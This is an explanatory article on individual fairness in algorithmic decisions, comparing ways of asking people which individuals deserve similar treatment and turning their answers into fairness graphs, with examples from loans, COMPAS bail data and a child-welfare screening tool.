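# Asking people which individuals deserve similar treatment, and building fairness graphs from their answers

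## Treating similar people similarly, and the missing measure of similarity

Individual fairness is the requirement that people who are similar with respect to a task receive similar outcomes. The idea comes from algorithmic fairness, a branch of computer science concerned with decisions that statistical models make or inform, such as who gets a loan, who gets a job interview, and who waits for trial in jail. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) gave the idea the mathematical form that researchers still use. That form requires a number for how similar any two people are with respect to the decision, and for most decisions nobody has such a number. Since 2019, some researchers have tried to work around this problem by asking people an easier question, whether two given individuals deserve similar treatment, and recording the answers as a network, or graph.

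### The requirement as a formula

In the notation now common, a decision system is individually fair if, for every pair of people x and y,

D′(f(x), f(y)) ≤ L · d(x, y)

Here f is the decision system, and f(x) is the outcome for person x. Dwork and colleagues let f(x) be a set of probabilities, such as a 70% chance of a loan, instead of a definite yes or no. D′ measures the gap between two people's outcomes. When the only outcomes are "loan" and "no loan", the simplest choice for D′ is the difference between their probabilities of getting a loan. d(x, y) measures how different the two people are for this task, with 0 meaning that they don't differ in any relevant way. L, the Lipschitz constant, is a fixed positive number that limits how large the gap in outcomes can be relative to the difference between the people. The 2011 definition omits L, which is equivalent to setting it to 1. Later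 papers, such as *FairExpand* (Salganik, Salha-Galvan and colleagues, 2025), include it.

Suppose a bank gives one applicant a 70% chance of a loan and another a 55% chance, the distance between them is 0.1, and L is 1. Their chances differ by 0.15, but the formula allows a difference of only 0.1, so the bank has violated the requirement. It could fix this by raising the second applicant's chance to 60% or lowering the first's to 65%. If the first applicant's chance stayed at 70%, a third applicant at distance 0.6 from the first could have a chance as low as 10%. If L were 2, the formula would allow the original pair to differ by 0.2, and the bank would have met the requirement.

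Probabilities let the system lower the chance of a yes gradually from the strongest applicant to the weakest. If every decision were a certain yes or a certain no, outcomes would differ by either 0 or 1, so with L at 1, any two people closer than distance 1 would have to get the same decision. If the applicants were lined up from strongest to weakest, each 0.05 from the next, every applicant would have to get the same decision as the next one, and so they would all get the same decision.

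The formula also compares people only with each other, so a bank that refuses everybody satisfies it. Dwork and colleagues therefore use it as a limit on a system that otherwise serves its owner's aims. Among the systems that satisfy the formula, they choose the one with the lowest expected loss. *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* (Jung, Kearns and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference between this kind of fairness and justice with a remark by Sidney Morgenbesser, who reportedly said after the Columbia University protests of the 1960s that the police had treated him unjustly but not unfairly. They had hit him without provocation, but they were doing the same to everyone else.

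### Where the distance was supposed to come from

All of this assumes that we already have d. Dwork and colleagues wanted d to express the truth about who is alike for the task or, failing that, society's best current approximation to it. They expected d to be public, open to revision, and either imposed by a regulator or proposed by a civil rights organisation. They did not trust whoever runs the system to choose it. A bank that wrote its own d could place every applicant it disliked far from every applicant it liked, and almost any decision would then satisfy the formula.

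They pointed to distances already in use, such as credit scores, and sketched the idea of asking a panel of experts to judge the distance between people, one pair at a time. But experts are expensive, and 1,000 people make 499,500 pairs. They left open how few questions would be enough, and called the availability of the distance one of the most challenging aspects of their framework.

Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, wrote that the need for a task-specific distance had prevented the use of individual fairness in practice. Seven years later, Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, still describe a bottleneck that has kept the idea from wide adoption, even in personalised medicine, where it would seem a natural fit. The principle itself has appeal, and participants in *Mapping Stakeholder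 Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) gave definitions of fairness that overwhelmingly matched it. The same study raises the question of what makes two job seekers similar, but leaves it open.

Computing the distance d from data requires judgments that the data do not supply. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) works through a hiring example in which the distance depends partly on the difference between two applicants' experience, divided by the largest such difference in the data. Somebody had to decide that experience should count that much, and that a year in one job equals a year in another. A learning algorithm will not settle these questions by itself either. Olson and colleagues call the task of turning notions of similarity into a distance ill-posed without further context, meaning that the records alone do not single out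 one answer.

### Groups and individuals

Most research on algorithmic fairness studies groups instead. Group fairness compares rates, such as how often black and white applicants get loans, or how often a system makes mistakes about them. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reported that a risk score used on defendants in Florida had wrongly rated as higher-risk 45% of the black defendants who did not reoffend within two years, against 23% of the white ones. But group rates can look right while individuals fare badly. Dwork and colleagues mention firms that interview enough minority candidates to pass an audit but take less care to invite the best of them. Individual fairness, in turn, can miss disparities between groups. If d puts most of one group far from most of another, the formula allows very different treatment on average, and *AI Fairness Beyond Complete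 Demographics* (2025) warns that enforcing individual fairness alone could make these disparities worse.

### From a distance to pairs

Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2019), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations*, proposed to stop asking for d. They argue that people find it difficult, if not impossible, to say how similar two individuals are, but much easier to judge who is equally deserving. Their example is academic hiring. Successful researchers in programming languages tend to collect fewer citations than those in machine learning, because the two fields publish differently. A recruiter who knows this can recognise that a machine-learning researcher with many citations and a programming-language researcher with fewer are equally strong candidates.

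The same recruiter could not put a number on the distance between two candidates. A distance based on citation counts would match the machine-learning researcher with a programming-language researcher who has the same count but is probably a star in that field. To correct for this, she would need a conversion rate between the fields, and very likely a different one for each career stage. She has a feel for individual cases but doesn't know these rates.

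The other example is university admission in the United States. Applicants can pay to retake the SAT, an entrance test, several times and report only their best score. An expert might judge a black student with a somewhat lower score to be as deserving as a white student with a slightly higher one. The recruiter corrects a poor measurement of research strength, which everyone agrees should count. The admissions expert also considers history and what admissions are for, so two people who agree about citations could well disagree here. A similarity judgment, meaning a person's answer to whether two individuals deserve similar treatment in a given decision, can rest on either sort of reason.

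Others had much the same idea that year. Ilvento treats fairness as something "one can identify but not necessarily describe", though she still aims to recover a distance. Jung and colleagues argue that people often cannot spell out their idea of fairness but can point to examples of it, and they quote the tennis player James Blake. After an umpire penalised Serena Williams in the 2018 US Open final, Blake wrote that he had said worse without being penalised. He compared her case with his own without giving a general rule for umpiring.

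It is less clear than these papers suggest how much easier the pair question is to answer. Lahoti and colleagues assume that it is easier without testing this, and Jung and colleagues present their own version of the claim as a belief. Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, cite older research suggesting that people find relative judgments easier than absolute ones, but a plain yes or no about a single pair is arguably an absolute judgment too. Lahoti and colleagues also warn that respondents (the people who supply the judgments) struggle when two people come from groups that are hard to compare, and that widespread bias may mislead even well-meaning respondents. The first problem could arise in their own example, but the recruiter there can make the comparison because she knows both fields.

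Yes-or-no answers about whether two people are similar carry less information than distances between people. *Elicited Adaptation* (Shah, 2026) compares the fairness requirements suited to each. In the original formula, the permitted gap between two people's scores grows with the distance between them. In the version for yes-or-no answers, any two people who count as similar must have scores within a fixed tolerance of each other, and the rule does not directly limit the gap for other pairs.

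### Six loan applicants

A graph consists of points, called nodes, and lines, called edges, that each join two nodes. In a fairness graph, the nodes are individuals, and an edge joins two people whom respondents judge to deserve similar treatment. For example, suppose six people apply for loans. A, B and C have long credit records, while D, E and F are recent immigrants with short ones. Suppose also that a short record lowers a person's credit score by about 60 points without making her any less likely to repay.

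| Applicant | Group | Credit score | Score allowing for a short record |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 740 | 740 |
| B | 1 | 720 | 720 |
| C | 1 | 650 | 650 |
| D | 2 | 640 | 700 |
| E | 2 | 590 | 650 |
| F | 2 | 540 | 600 |

A loan officer has a feel for this but no formula. (If she could write out the last column, nobody would need to ask her about pairs.) She goes through all 15 possible pairs and finds three of them alike: A and B, B and D, C and E. The graph then has six nodes and three edges:

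A — B — D        C — E        F

C and D have the closest credit scores of any two applicants, 10 points apart, but no edge joins them because the officer judges D's 640 to be the better record. F has no edges. A stranger could not tell from the drawing alone whether the officer had compared F with the others and found no match or had never looked at F. Salganik and colleagues face the same ambiguity when they try to predict missing edges.

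The officer finds A like B and B like D, but not A like D, because two differences too small to bother her add up to one that does. Her judgments are therefore not transitive, since a transitive relation would require A to be like D whenever A is like B and B is like D. Suppose instead that she had sorted the applicants into piles of equals and put A, B and D together. Each pile is an equivalence class, a set of individuals all judged equally deserving, and every pair within it gets an edge. The graph would then have four edges, including one between A and D, whether or not she would have judged them alike if asked about only those two.

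Without the edges between groups, B–D and C–E, only A–B would remain, and the bank could approve A, B and C and refuse D, E and F without breaking an edge. Shah similarly points out that rules comparing people only within their own community allow everyone in one community to get a score of zero and everyone in another to get a score of one.

### The COMPAS data

Lahoti and colleagues tested their method on three datasets, but nobody answered questions about pairs for any of them. They used statistical models in place of respondents for simulated university applicants, residents' star ratings from a website for American neighbourhoods, and existing risk scores for criminal defendants. Researchers who did question people, including Wang and colleagues, Jung and colleagues, and Shah, studied the same defendants.

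The defendants come from Broward County, Florida, and their scores come from COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial tool that rates the risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. ProPublica obtained the scores of all 18,610 people rated there in 2013 and 2014, kept the 11,757 who were awaiting trial, and matched them to public criminal records by name and date of birth. In a sample of 400 cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong. The file that many researchers use covers 7,214 defendants and gives their age, sex, race, criminal history and score, and whether they were arrested again within two years. A profile, the description shown to a respondent, can therefore be short and still concern a real person and a grave decision. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that the file wrongly includes 998 reoffenders, because ProPublica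 applied its two-year cutoff only to people who had not reoffended. This error raises the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1% but barely changes accuracy or the rates of false alarms and misses. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) notes that the file lacks several risk factors that COMPAS considers. It also relays advice against demonstrating new fairness methods on these records, since results without the proper context can mislead the debate about criminal justice. Criminal Justice Datasheets' *Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions (COMPAS)* adds that the records name the defendants and that ProPublica has not updated them since 2017.

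## Wording the question

The loan officer judged which applicants were alike, but nobody told her what "alike" meant, and she could only answer yes or no. Researchers who collect similarity judgments have to decide what to ask and which answers to allow, and these choices can lead the same respondent to produce quite different graphs.

### Four meanings of "similar"

Researchers in this field use four questions interchangeably: whether two people are similar, whether they are equally deserving, whether they are equally risky, and whether they should get the same outcome. Suppose two defendants are awaiting a bail decision. Both are 24, face a burglary charge and have two earlier convictions, but one has a job and a home and the other has neither. A respondent could call them similar because their records match. She could also think they are not equally risky, because the man without a home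 is more likely to be arrested again. She might still find them equally deserving of release, since homelessness is not an offence. Whether she wants the same outcome for both depends on how much risk she accepts. If both men fall below her limit, she would release both. If only one does, she may reluctantly release only him.

The survey by Wang and colleagues, in which 20 people judged the same 200 defendants, contains real cases of this. Respondents rated how likely each defendant was to commit another crime within two years, on a five-point scale, and then said whether the defendant should get bail. The most lenient respondent granted bail to 76.5% of the defendants they had rated "extremely likely" to reoffend. In more than a third of the possible pairs within that category, therefore, one defendant would get bail and the other would not. Another respondent refused bail to everyone they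 had put in that category.

The two sets of answers differed even though the payment encouraged similar answers. Wang and colleagues added $0.10 to a respondent's bonus for each bail answer that matched whether the defendant had stayed out of trouble, and deducted $0.10 for each that didn't. The bonus therefore rewarded people for answering "Should this person get bail?" as a forecast, although it sounds like a question about what is right.

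When there are only two possible outcomes, asking who should get the same one can pair people whom the respondent does not consider alike. Suppose the loan officer would lend to anyone whose score, allowing for a short record, is 650 or more. She then wants the same outcome for A, B, C, D and E, which makes ten pairs, although she found only three pairs alike. The ten resulting edges would show only that all five applicants meet her cut-off for lending.

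Some wordings combine two of the four questions. For the COMPAS data, Lahoti and colleagues wanted to know whether two defendants were similar both in deserving parole and in staying out of trouble afterwards. Somebody who finds the two men above equally deserving but not equally risky would have no correct answer. Jung and colleagues describe the question in their student study as whether two defendants should be treated, or predicted, equally, which has the same problem.

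Some respondents also answer a different question from the one they were asked. Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021), in *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, interviewed 12 parents and social-work students about a tool that predicts which children are at high risk of abuse. Some of them called the treatment of a pair unfair when they simply thought the tool had got one of the two cases wrong, which is a judgment about accuracy and doesn't require comparing two people. Even "better treatment" is unclear in this setting, because a high-risk classification can bring help to the child and an investigation to the parents.

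The safest wording names the decision and asks whether two people deserve similar treatment in it, because an edge between them will later require that treatment. Asking whether they are "equally risky" is a good substitute only if risk is the only thing that should count.

### Yes or no on a pair

*Should these two applicants be treated alike when the bank decides on their loans?*

A yes adds an edge to the graph, and a no leaves it unchanged, though the researcher at least knows that the respondent considered the pair. But "no" can mean either that the two people must be treated differently or that they need not be treated the same. Cheng and colleagues ran into this ambiguity when they asked whether a fair tool should classify equal proportions of different groups, such as boys and girls, as high-risk. One parent found the question "weird" because answering no seemed to mean that the proportions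 should not be equal, when he only meant that they didn't have to be. Individual fairness limits how differently a system may treat similar people and never requires it to treat anyone differently, so for a fairness graph a no has to mean "need not". Researchers should explain this in the instructions to respondents.

Respondents must also decide for themselves how similar two people need to be to deserve similar treatment. Two loan officers who agree on the strength of all six applicants would draw different graphs if one tolerated a gap of 20 points and the other a gap of 50.

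Forcing a yes or no also makes people guess when they have no view or can't tell, and their guesses look the same as considered answers. Cheng and colleagues added two options, "not comfortable answering" and "no opinion".

A yes may also express a general rule more than a judgment about the two people. One participant gave equal priority to two families that differed only in race. Cheng and colleagues interpreted her choice as a way of making sure that the tool treats the races equally. If they are right, a single edge between the two families records very little of her rule.

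### Four options with a direction

*Which of these must hold: B and D get the same treatment; B is treated at least as well as D; D is treated at least as well as B; or none of these?*

Jung and colleagues propose these four options and record the answers as ordered pairs. The pair (x, x′) means that x′ must be treated at least as well as x. If h(x) is the probability that the system gives x the favourable outcome, the encoding is:

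| Answer | Pairs recorded | What the system must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| B at least as well as D | (D, B) | h(B) ≥ h(D) |
| D at least as well as B | (B, D) | h(D) ≥ h(B) |
| B and D alike | (D, B) and (B, D) | h(B) = h(D) |
| No constraint | none | nothing |

"Alike" needs no separate rule, because two numbers are equal if each is at least as large as the other. In a drawing, each ordered pair would be an arrow, and an ordinary edge would be two arrows in opposite directions.

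The direction of the comparison matters for applicants C and D, because the officer thinks D is stronger despite D's slightly lower credit score. If she can only answer yes or no, she has to say that they are not alike, and the bank can still lend to C and refuse D. With four options, she can say that D must be treated at least as well as C, which rules this out.

When Cheng and colleagues interviewed participants about two cases that differed only in the child's age, five wanted equal priority and six put the younger child first. A yes-or-no question about equal priority would have recorded six noes, but not that all six put the younger child first.

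However, their options were stronger than those Jung and colleagues propose. "Prioritise A" meant that only A should be classified as high-risk, whereas "A at least as well as B" also allows equal treatment. A bank that refuses everybody satisfies every answer in the table above, but it would violate any answer of the form "only A should get the loan". A researcher who records a strict preference as a weak one therefore loses information, and one who records a weak preference as strict adds a claim the respondent didn't make.

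The options also differ from their encoding. A respondent who picks "alike" says that either both people or neither must get the favourable outcome, but the encoding only requires equal probabilities. If a bank gave B and D a 50% chance each and drew lots for them separately, half the time one would get a loan and the other would not, yet the constraint would still hold. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that the encoding relaxes what people said. They also did not test the four options, since their students only said whether two defendants should be treated equally.

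### Piles and ratings

*Sort these applicants into piles, so that everyone in a pile is equally deserving of a loan.*

*How suitable is this applicant for a loan, on a scale from 1 to 5?*

Both questions produce equivalence classes, in the second case because the researcher treats everyone with the same rating as one class. Ratings are attractive because they need one answer per person instead of one per pair. Wang and colleagues' respondents took 71 minutes on average to answer three questions about each of 200 defendants, or about 21 seconds per defendant, and 200 ratings imply an answer for each of 19,900 pairs. Wang and colleagues also point out that organisations often have records of past judgments about individuals, whereas someone would have to collect comparisons from scratch.

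Suppose the loan officer gives A a 5, B and D a 4, C and E a 3, and F a 2. If we keep only whether two ratings are equal, we get the edges B–D and C–E, and the other 13 pairs all count as different. A and B, whose ratings differ by one, are then treated as no more alike than A and F, whose ratings differ by three. We also lose the order, so the classes alone don't show whether D ranks above or below C. The edge between A and B, which the officer drew when she compared them directly, disappears too. By her reckoning, A and B are 20 points apart, just like B and D, but A and B fall on opposite sides of a boundary between two ratings.

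Wang and colleagues tried three methods of learning a distance from their ratings. They note that two of the methods lose information because they treat the ratings only as categories. For the other method, they turned the ratings into comparisons, such as that a defendant rated 2 is closer to one rated 3 than to one rated 5. These comparisons use the order of the ratings without requiring the steps between them to be equal.

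The same rating may also mean different things when different people give it. Lahoti and colleagues collected and averaged the one-to-five-star ratings that current and former residents had given about 1,500 American neighbourhoods for crime and safety. They warn that residents tend to think well of their own neighbourhood. Two neighbourhoods with the same average could therefore have equally contented residents without being equally safe.

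### Ranking within a group

*Rank the applicants with short credit records from strongest to weakest.*

Lahoti and colleagues suggest ranking people within each group when groups are difficult to compare or bias is widespread. Such a ranking orders everyone in a group but doesn't show how they compare with people outside it. To connect the groups, they draw edges between people with the same relative rank, such as the top tenth of one group and the top tenth of another. They call the result a between-group quantile graph.

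A sound ranking can still produce edges that the respondent would reject. The loan officer would rank A, B, C in one group and D, E, F in the other. Matching the ranks joins A with D, B with E and C with F, but she judged none of these pairs alike, because she finds the second group somewhat weaker even after allowing for the short records. Lahoti and colleagues are open about assuming that people at the same rank are similar. Their COMPAS graph, which they built from existing risk scores, treats such people as similar whatever their true risk. A researcher who believes that the remaining difference results from past injustice may want exactly these edges, but the respondents have not expressed that belief.

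### Triplet questions

*Is this chest X-ray more similar to that one or to the other, in terms of the evidence for pneumonia?*

The example is from Olson and colleagues. In Ilvento's formal definition of the triplet question, the answer for people a, b and c and a distance D is 1 if D(a, b) < D(a, c), and 0 otherwise. Respondents don't have to decide how similar two people must be to count as alike, so lenient and strict respondents can give the same answers. Under this definition a tie counts as an answer for c, so Ilvento also considers a version in which respondents may say that the comparison is too close to call. In another variant, respondents say which of two separate pairs is closer together.

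The drawback is that no single triplet answer creates an edge. If we ask the loan officer whether F is more like E or more like A, she will say E, but only because A is even further from F, not because she thinks E and F are alike. To get a fairness graph out of triplets, a researcher first has to fit a distance to many answers and then choose a cut-off below which two people count as similar. The researcher, instead of the loan officer, then decides how alike two people must be to share an edge.

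Triplet answers are also unreliable when the two distances being compared are about equal. Ilvento's basic scheme assumes that respondents always answer correctly. Olson and colleagues instead treat each answer as partly random, with the chance of a right answer depending on the gap between the two squared distances. At a gap of 0, either answer is equally likely. At a gap of 1, the answer is right 73% of the time, and at 3, it is right 95% of the time. They did not check this assumption against human answers about fairness.

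### Distances in numbers

*On a scale from 0 to 1, how different are these two applicants for the purpose of this loan?*

Each such answer gives a value of d that can go straight into the formula for individual fairness. Ilvento assumes these answers take a great deal of effort, because people are not used to producing a consistent set of distances, and because each new distance may be harder to give than the last. If A and B are 0.1 apart, and so are B and D, then A and D can be at most 0.2 apart. A respondent who says 0.4 has to change one of her answers, and the more answers she has given, the more she has to keep consistent.

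Ilvento's scheme therefore keeps such questions to a minimum. It uses triplets to line people up by their distance from one reference person, and asks for numbers only at a few points along the line. Comparing so many people with the same person risks anchoring, meaning the reference person may influence all the judgments. Ilvento leaves this problem to future work on question design.

### Are comparisons really easier?

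The case for asking about pairs or triplets depends on the claim that people find comparisons easier than absolute judgments. For triplets, this field offers little support for that claim. Olson and colleagues write that triplet questions are often psychologically easier than asking how similar two people are, but they cite Ilvento, who only expected this to be true. Ilvento does mention that computer vision researchers have used triplet questions successfully.

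The older research that Wang and colleagues cite is a psychology paper, *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (Stewart, Brown and Chater, 2005). It covers experiments in which people hear a tone, for example, and have to name its place in a fixed set. People can reliably identify only about five pitches, even when they can tell any two neighbouring tones apart, and only about three levels of saltiness. *A sequential model of two-choice intensity identification* likewise describes people as able to name only a handful of levels but to distinguish possibly hundreds when comparing them. People's answers also drift towards whatever they saw or heard just before. Stewart and colleagues explain these results by proposing that people judge each item only by comparing it with the previous one.

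If this carries over to judgments about people, a scale with many more than five points would add little, and the order in which respondents see people would affect the ratings (Wang and colleagues shuffled it). But unlike tones, which differ in one physical respect and each have a correct label, defendants differ in many respects, and nobody can look up which two of them deserve the same treatment.

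Guest, Adelman and Kent (2016), in *Relative judgement is relatively difficult*, showed people lines of eight different lengths, one after another, and asked how big the jump was from each line to the next. People did poorly, and the pattern of their errors did not fit the earlier explanation by Stewart and colleagues. Reporting the size of a jump is much like saying how far apart two applicants are, so this result is mainly evidence against asking for numerical distances. Laming (2023), in *Autocorrelation in category judgement*, argues that people have no absolute sense of magnitudes or of the differences between them. In his model, they can only tell whether something is greater than, less than or about the same as what came before, and the comparison becomes less certain as the difference grows.

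Experiments with online workers are closer to the tasks at issue here. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) reports that scores often contained significantly more noise per answer than comparisons, although a score out of 100 could in principle carry far more information than a comparison, which has only two possible results. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) describes seven experiments on Amazon's crowdsourcing platform, in which turning people's scores into an order very often produced more errors than asking them for the order directly, and scoring typically took longer. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) compares the two kinds of answer in six experiments and finds the clearest differences in the more subjective ones, such as guessing ages from photographs and judging taglines. This last finding is only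 suggestive because it rests on p-values, which also fall as the number of answers rises, and the experiments ranged from 388 to 1,000 answers.

All three studies compared asking for scores with asking which of two things is greater or better. Their evidence for comparisons is therefore strongest for the most similar fairness format, "B at least as well as D". It applies much less to "are these two alike?", which requires a threshold, or to triplets, which require people to compare two differences. None of the fairness studies above tested the formats against each other on the same respondents.

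Comparing people can be hard however the question is worded. Participants in the study by Cheng and colleagues struggled with cases that differed in many ways at once. One resorted to counting factors. Race favored one case, while public assistance and income favored the other, so the participant chose the second, two to one.

| Format | What one answer gives | Burden on the respondent | Main risk |
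|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no on a pair | An edge or no edge | Light, but each pair needs its own answer | "No" may mean "need not" or "must not", and thresholds vary |
| Four options on a pair | An edge, a direction or no constraint | A little heavier than yes or no | People may mean "better" when the record says "at least as well" |
| Sorting into piles | Edges between all members of a pile | Many people to keep in mind at once | Small differences add up within a pile |
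| Rating from 1 to 5 | A place on a scale | Light, with one answer per person | Keeping only equality discards order and distance, and people use the scale differently |
| Ranking within a group | The order of everyone in the group | Grows with the size of the group | Matching ranks assumes that the groups are equally deserving |
| Triplet question | Which of two people is closer to a third | Three people to consider at once | No edge without a fitted distance and a cut-off |
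| Distance in numbers | A value of d | Heaviest, since the numbers must fit together | Inconsistent answers and anchoring |

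## Choosing respondents and what they are shown

Before collecting answers, researchers have to decide whom to ask and what to tell respondents about the people they compare. A loan officer, a loan applicant and a stranger may judge the same pair differently, and any of them may judge it differently if the profile leaves something out.

### Whose judgment to ask for

Jung and colleagues doubt that researchers alone should define fairness. They cite philosophers who hold that the best judges are the people a decision affects and the experts who understand its context.

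Affected people know about consequences that no record contains. Cheng and colleagues mention a tool for setting school hours in Boston. Its designers wanted to cut bus costs, improve racial equity and allow for the different sleep patterns of younger and older pupils. They overlooked families with children at several schools, and the new hours would have been especially hard on poorer parents with inflexible jobs. The tool failed without the support of the city's families. Affected people arguably also deserve a say in the decision, even when someone else knows more about it. But they have something to gain from their answers. An applicant who knows that she is D has a reason to judge D similar to B, so it is safer to ask her about strangers.

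Experts, like the recruiter who knew both research fields, can read a record better than other people. But knowing what a conviction at 18 predicts doesn't settle how much it should count against somebody at 40. Experts may also have made the decisions that the new system is supposed to improve on.

The general public is a natural choice if, as Dwork and colleagues wanted, the measure of similarity should express society's best current view. It is also the easiest group to recruit in large numbers, through paid survey websites. But the people who answer are not a cross-section of the public. Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, accepted only people in the United States who had a bachelor's degree and an approval rate of at least 98% for earlier work on the site.

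When researchers question students, it is mostly for convenience. Jung and colleagues asked 43 undergraduates at a research university about 50 random pairs of defendants each. They suggest that prison inmates would be the right people to ask about COMPAS, but found them hard to reach. They acknowledge that the students had no stake in the tool and that nobody should change it based on their answers, but the answers were good enough to test whether the method works.

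### Twenty former jurors

Wang and colleagues used the survey site Prolific to recruit 29 people in the United States who said they had served on a jury. Jury service gives people some practice in judging others, but jurors decide on guilt and leave bail to judges, so these respondents were not experts on bail decisions. As far as anyone knows, they were not affected by those decisions either.

Each respondent saw the same 200 defendants, whom Wang and colleagues had drawn at random from 1,000 COMPAS cases used in an earlier study. Respondents estimated each defendant's risk, decided on bail, and said how confident they were in the bail decision. Wang and colleagues used five-point scales for the risk estimate and the confidence rating, partly because ten-point scales take longer to answer. They paid respondents £8.50 plus a bonus for a survey that took 71 minutes on average, or about £7.20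 an hour before the bonus. They then discarded anyone who failed the five attention checks or finished in under 45 minutes (less than 14 seconds per defendant), which left 20 people.

Their bail decisions matched what the defendants went on to do 62.4% of the time. Respondents in two earlier studies of the same task had managed 62.1% and 60.2%, so this panel was about as good at forecasting as other lay people. But its members differed a great deal in how much risk they would accept:

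| Respondent's estimate of another crime | Average share given bail | Highest share from any respondent | Lowest share from any respondent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely unlikely | 99.6% | 100% | 96.8% |
| Unlikely | 96.6% | 100% | 77.9% |
| Neither | 84.7% | 100% | 50.0% |
| Likely | 43.1% | 95.6% | 0% |
| Extremely likely | 18.9% | 76.5% | 0% |

Two people can agree about a defendant's risk and still disagree about what he deserves. Among defendants they considered likely to reoffend, one respondent released nearly everybody and another released nobody. Wang and colleagues don't give the counts, so some of these percentages may rest on few cases. For example, 13 defendants out of 17 would produce the 76.5%. But the range for "likely" is so wide that small numbers probably don't explain all of it.

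The bonus for bail answers that matched the defendants' records probably narrowed these differences, if it had any effect. Someone with average accuracy earned about $5 from it, and a respondent who wanted to release a man despite expecting him to reoffend could expect to earn less by saying so. Such a bonus is a sensible way to get careful forecasts but a poor way to find out what people think is fair, because there is no record to check a view about fairness against.

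Wang and colleagues assume that people's judgments reflect the measure of similarity they believe in, and later fitted distances to the risk ratings. The bonus did not depend on those ratings, but the rating question also asked for a forecast, so a respondent could give two defendants equal ratings without thinking they deserve the same treatment.

Confidence was not a reliable sign of a better answer either. Respondents were right 64.9% of the time when they were confident and 61.9% when they were not. One respondent was right in 82.8% of confident answers and 59.4% of the others, but another did slightly worse when confident (58.0%) than when not (62.1%). Giving more weight to confident answers would improve the first person's forecasts but harm the second's.

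### Parents, social workers and a child abuse hotline

Cheng and colleagues came closer to asking the people concerned. Since August 2016, staff who answer child abuse calls in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have seen a risk score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool before deciding whether to investigate. Cheng and colleagues made up cases based on the county's data and converted the scores into "high risk" and "low risk". They interviewed eight social-work students, five of whom had experience as social workers, and four parents recruited through social media and parents' groups.

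Each interview took about 90 minutes by video call, and participants received $30. They thought aloud as they compared 14 fixed pairs of cases, starting with pairs that differed in only one respect. Cheng and colleagues hid the tool's predictions at this stage to learn how participants thought the cases should be treated before they saw how the tool treated them. Afterwards participants looked at random pairs with the predictions showing, and ranked the features by how much each should count towards two cases being similar.

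All 12 participants gave the same answer on only one of the 14 pairs. The cases in that pair differed in the kind of abuse alleged and the age of the alleged abuser, and everyone put the more serious allegation first. On another pair, which differed in race and the number of earlier reports, 11 put the family with more reports first. Most participants wanted equal priority when the only difference was race, the child's gender or the alleged abuser's gender.

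Participants disagreed when several less decisive features differed at once. In one pair, the cases differed in the number of parents, the wealth of the area and the alleged abuser's relationship to the child. Five participants wanted equal priority, and six prioritized the child who had a single parent, lived in the poorer area and was allegedly abused by someone other than a parent. In another pair, the cases differed in the number of parents and the child's age and gender, and the answers split four, five and three.

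The same people also answered questions about groups. They wanted the tool to be equally accurate for different groups in 66.7% of their answers, and to classify equal shares of each group as high-risk in 43.3%. Their reasons tended to carry over between the two kinds of question. One participant who had put a younger child first later cited that choice when she rejected equal high-risk rates across ages.

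Cheng and colleagues saw no difference between the answers of parents and social workers, but the study included only four parents, so this is weak evidence that it doesn't matter which group one asks. For ethical reasons, they also left out the people with the most at stake, interviewing no parents who had dealt with the county's child welfare system and no children. A study of this kind can easily end up with respondents who resemble the affected people but have never been through the process.

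### How much a profile should contain

The tool's developers could draw on more than 100 screening features, too many for anyone to compare by eye. Cheng and colleagues left out many of them for this reason, and because participants already struggled with the shorter profiles.

Participants filled in what the profiles left out. Some made up a story about each family and compared the stories. One pointed out that families receive public assistance for many reasons, and that depending on the reason, it could protect the child or be a sign of trouble. Two respondents who read the same line on a profile may therefore picture quite different families, and may disagree about a pair for reasons unrelated to fairness.

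A short profile also fits many real people. According to Cheng and colleagues, if a respondent puts case A ahead of case B, the answer could mean that cases like A should have a higher risk score on average, or that a typical case like A should. Either way, the respondent has not judged an unusual case whose distinguishing facts the profile left out.

Some facts are better left out, such as what later happened to the people being compared. Jung and colleagues told their students each defendant's age, sex, race, criminal history and the severity of the charge, but not whether the defendant had been arrested again. A bank or a court has to decide without knowing the outcome, and a respondent who knew that one of two similar defendants had reoffended might well stop seeing them as similar.

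### Showing or hiding race

Suppose we show the loan officer only the applicants' credit scores and hide which of them have short credit records. She now finds A and B alike, at 740 and 720, and C and D alike, at 650 and 640. The edges B–D and C–E disappear, because she drew them only by allowing for the short records. Hiding the group stopped her from correcting a score that was already unfair to immigrants.

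Race raises the same problem. Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, gives a version of the SAT example in which a university adds points to black applicants' scores, so that a white applicant with 1400 and a black applicant with 1250 count as similar. A respondent who sees only the scores can't judge them similar on that basis. Jung and colleagues showed race on their profiles for a similar reason, so that a student who believed that the police watch minorities more closely could give less weight to a black defendant's record. The students received no guidance about fairness, so they could also ignore race or criminal history.

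A respondent who sees race can also hold it against someone. Fleisher's contrasting example is a university that prefers white applicants because racism on campus and in the job market makes them more likely to succeed. Both universities use race to decide who is similar, so we can't tell them apart by the idea of similarity alone. We also need a moral judgment about which uses of race are fair.

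Participants in the study by Cheng and colleagues disagreed in this way. Six of the 12 thought the tool should not take a family's race into account. One of them feared that using race would let in systemic racism, though she was willing to use it for reporting disparities afterwards. Another participant wanted families of colour to have priority because they had always been worse affected. Neither could have expressed these views through a pair of cases if the profiles had left out race.

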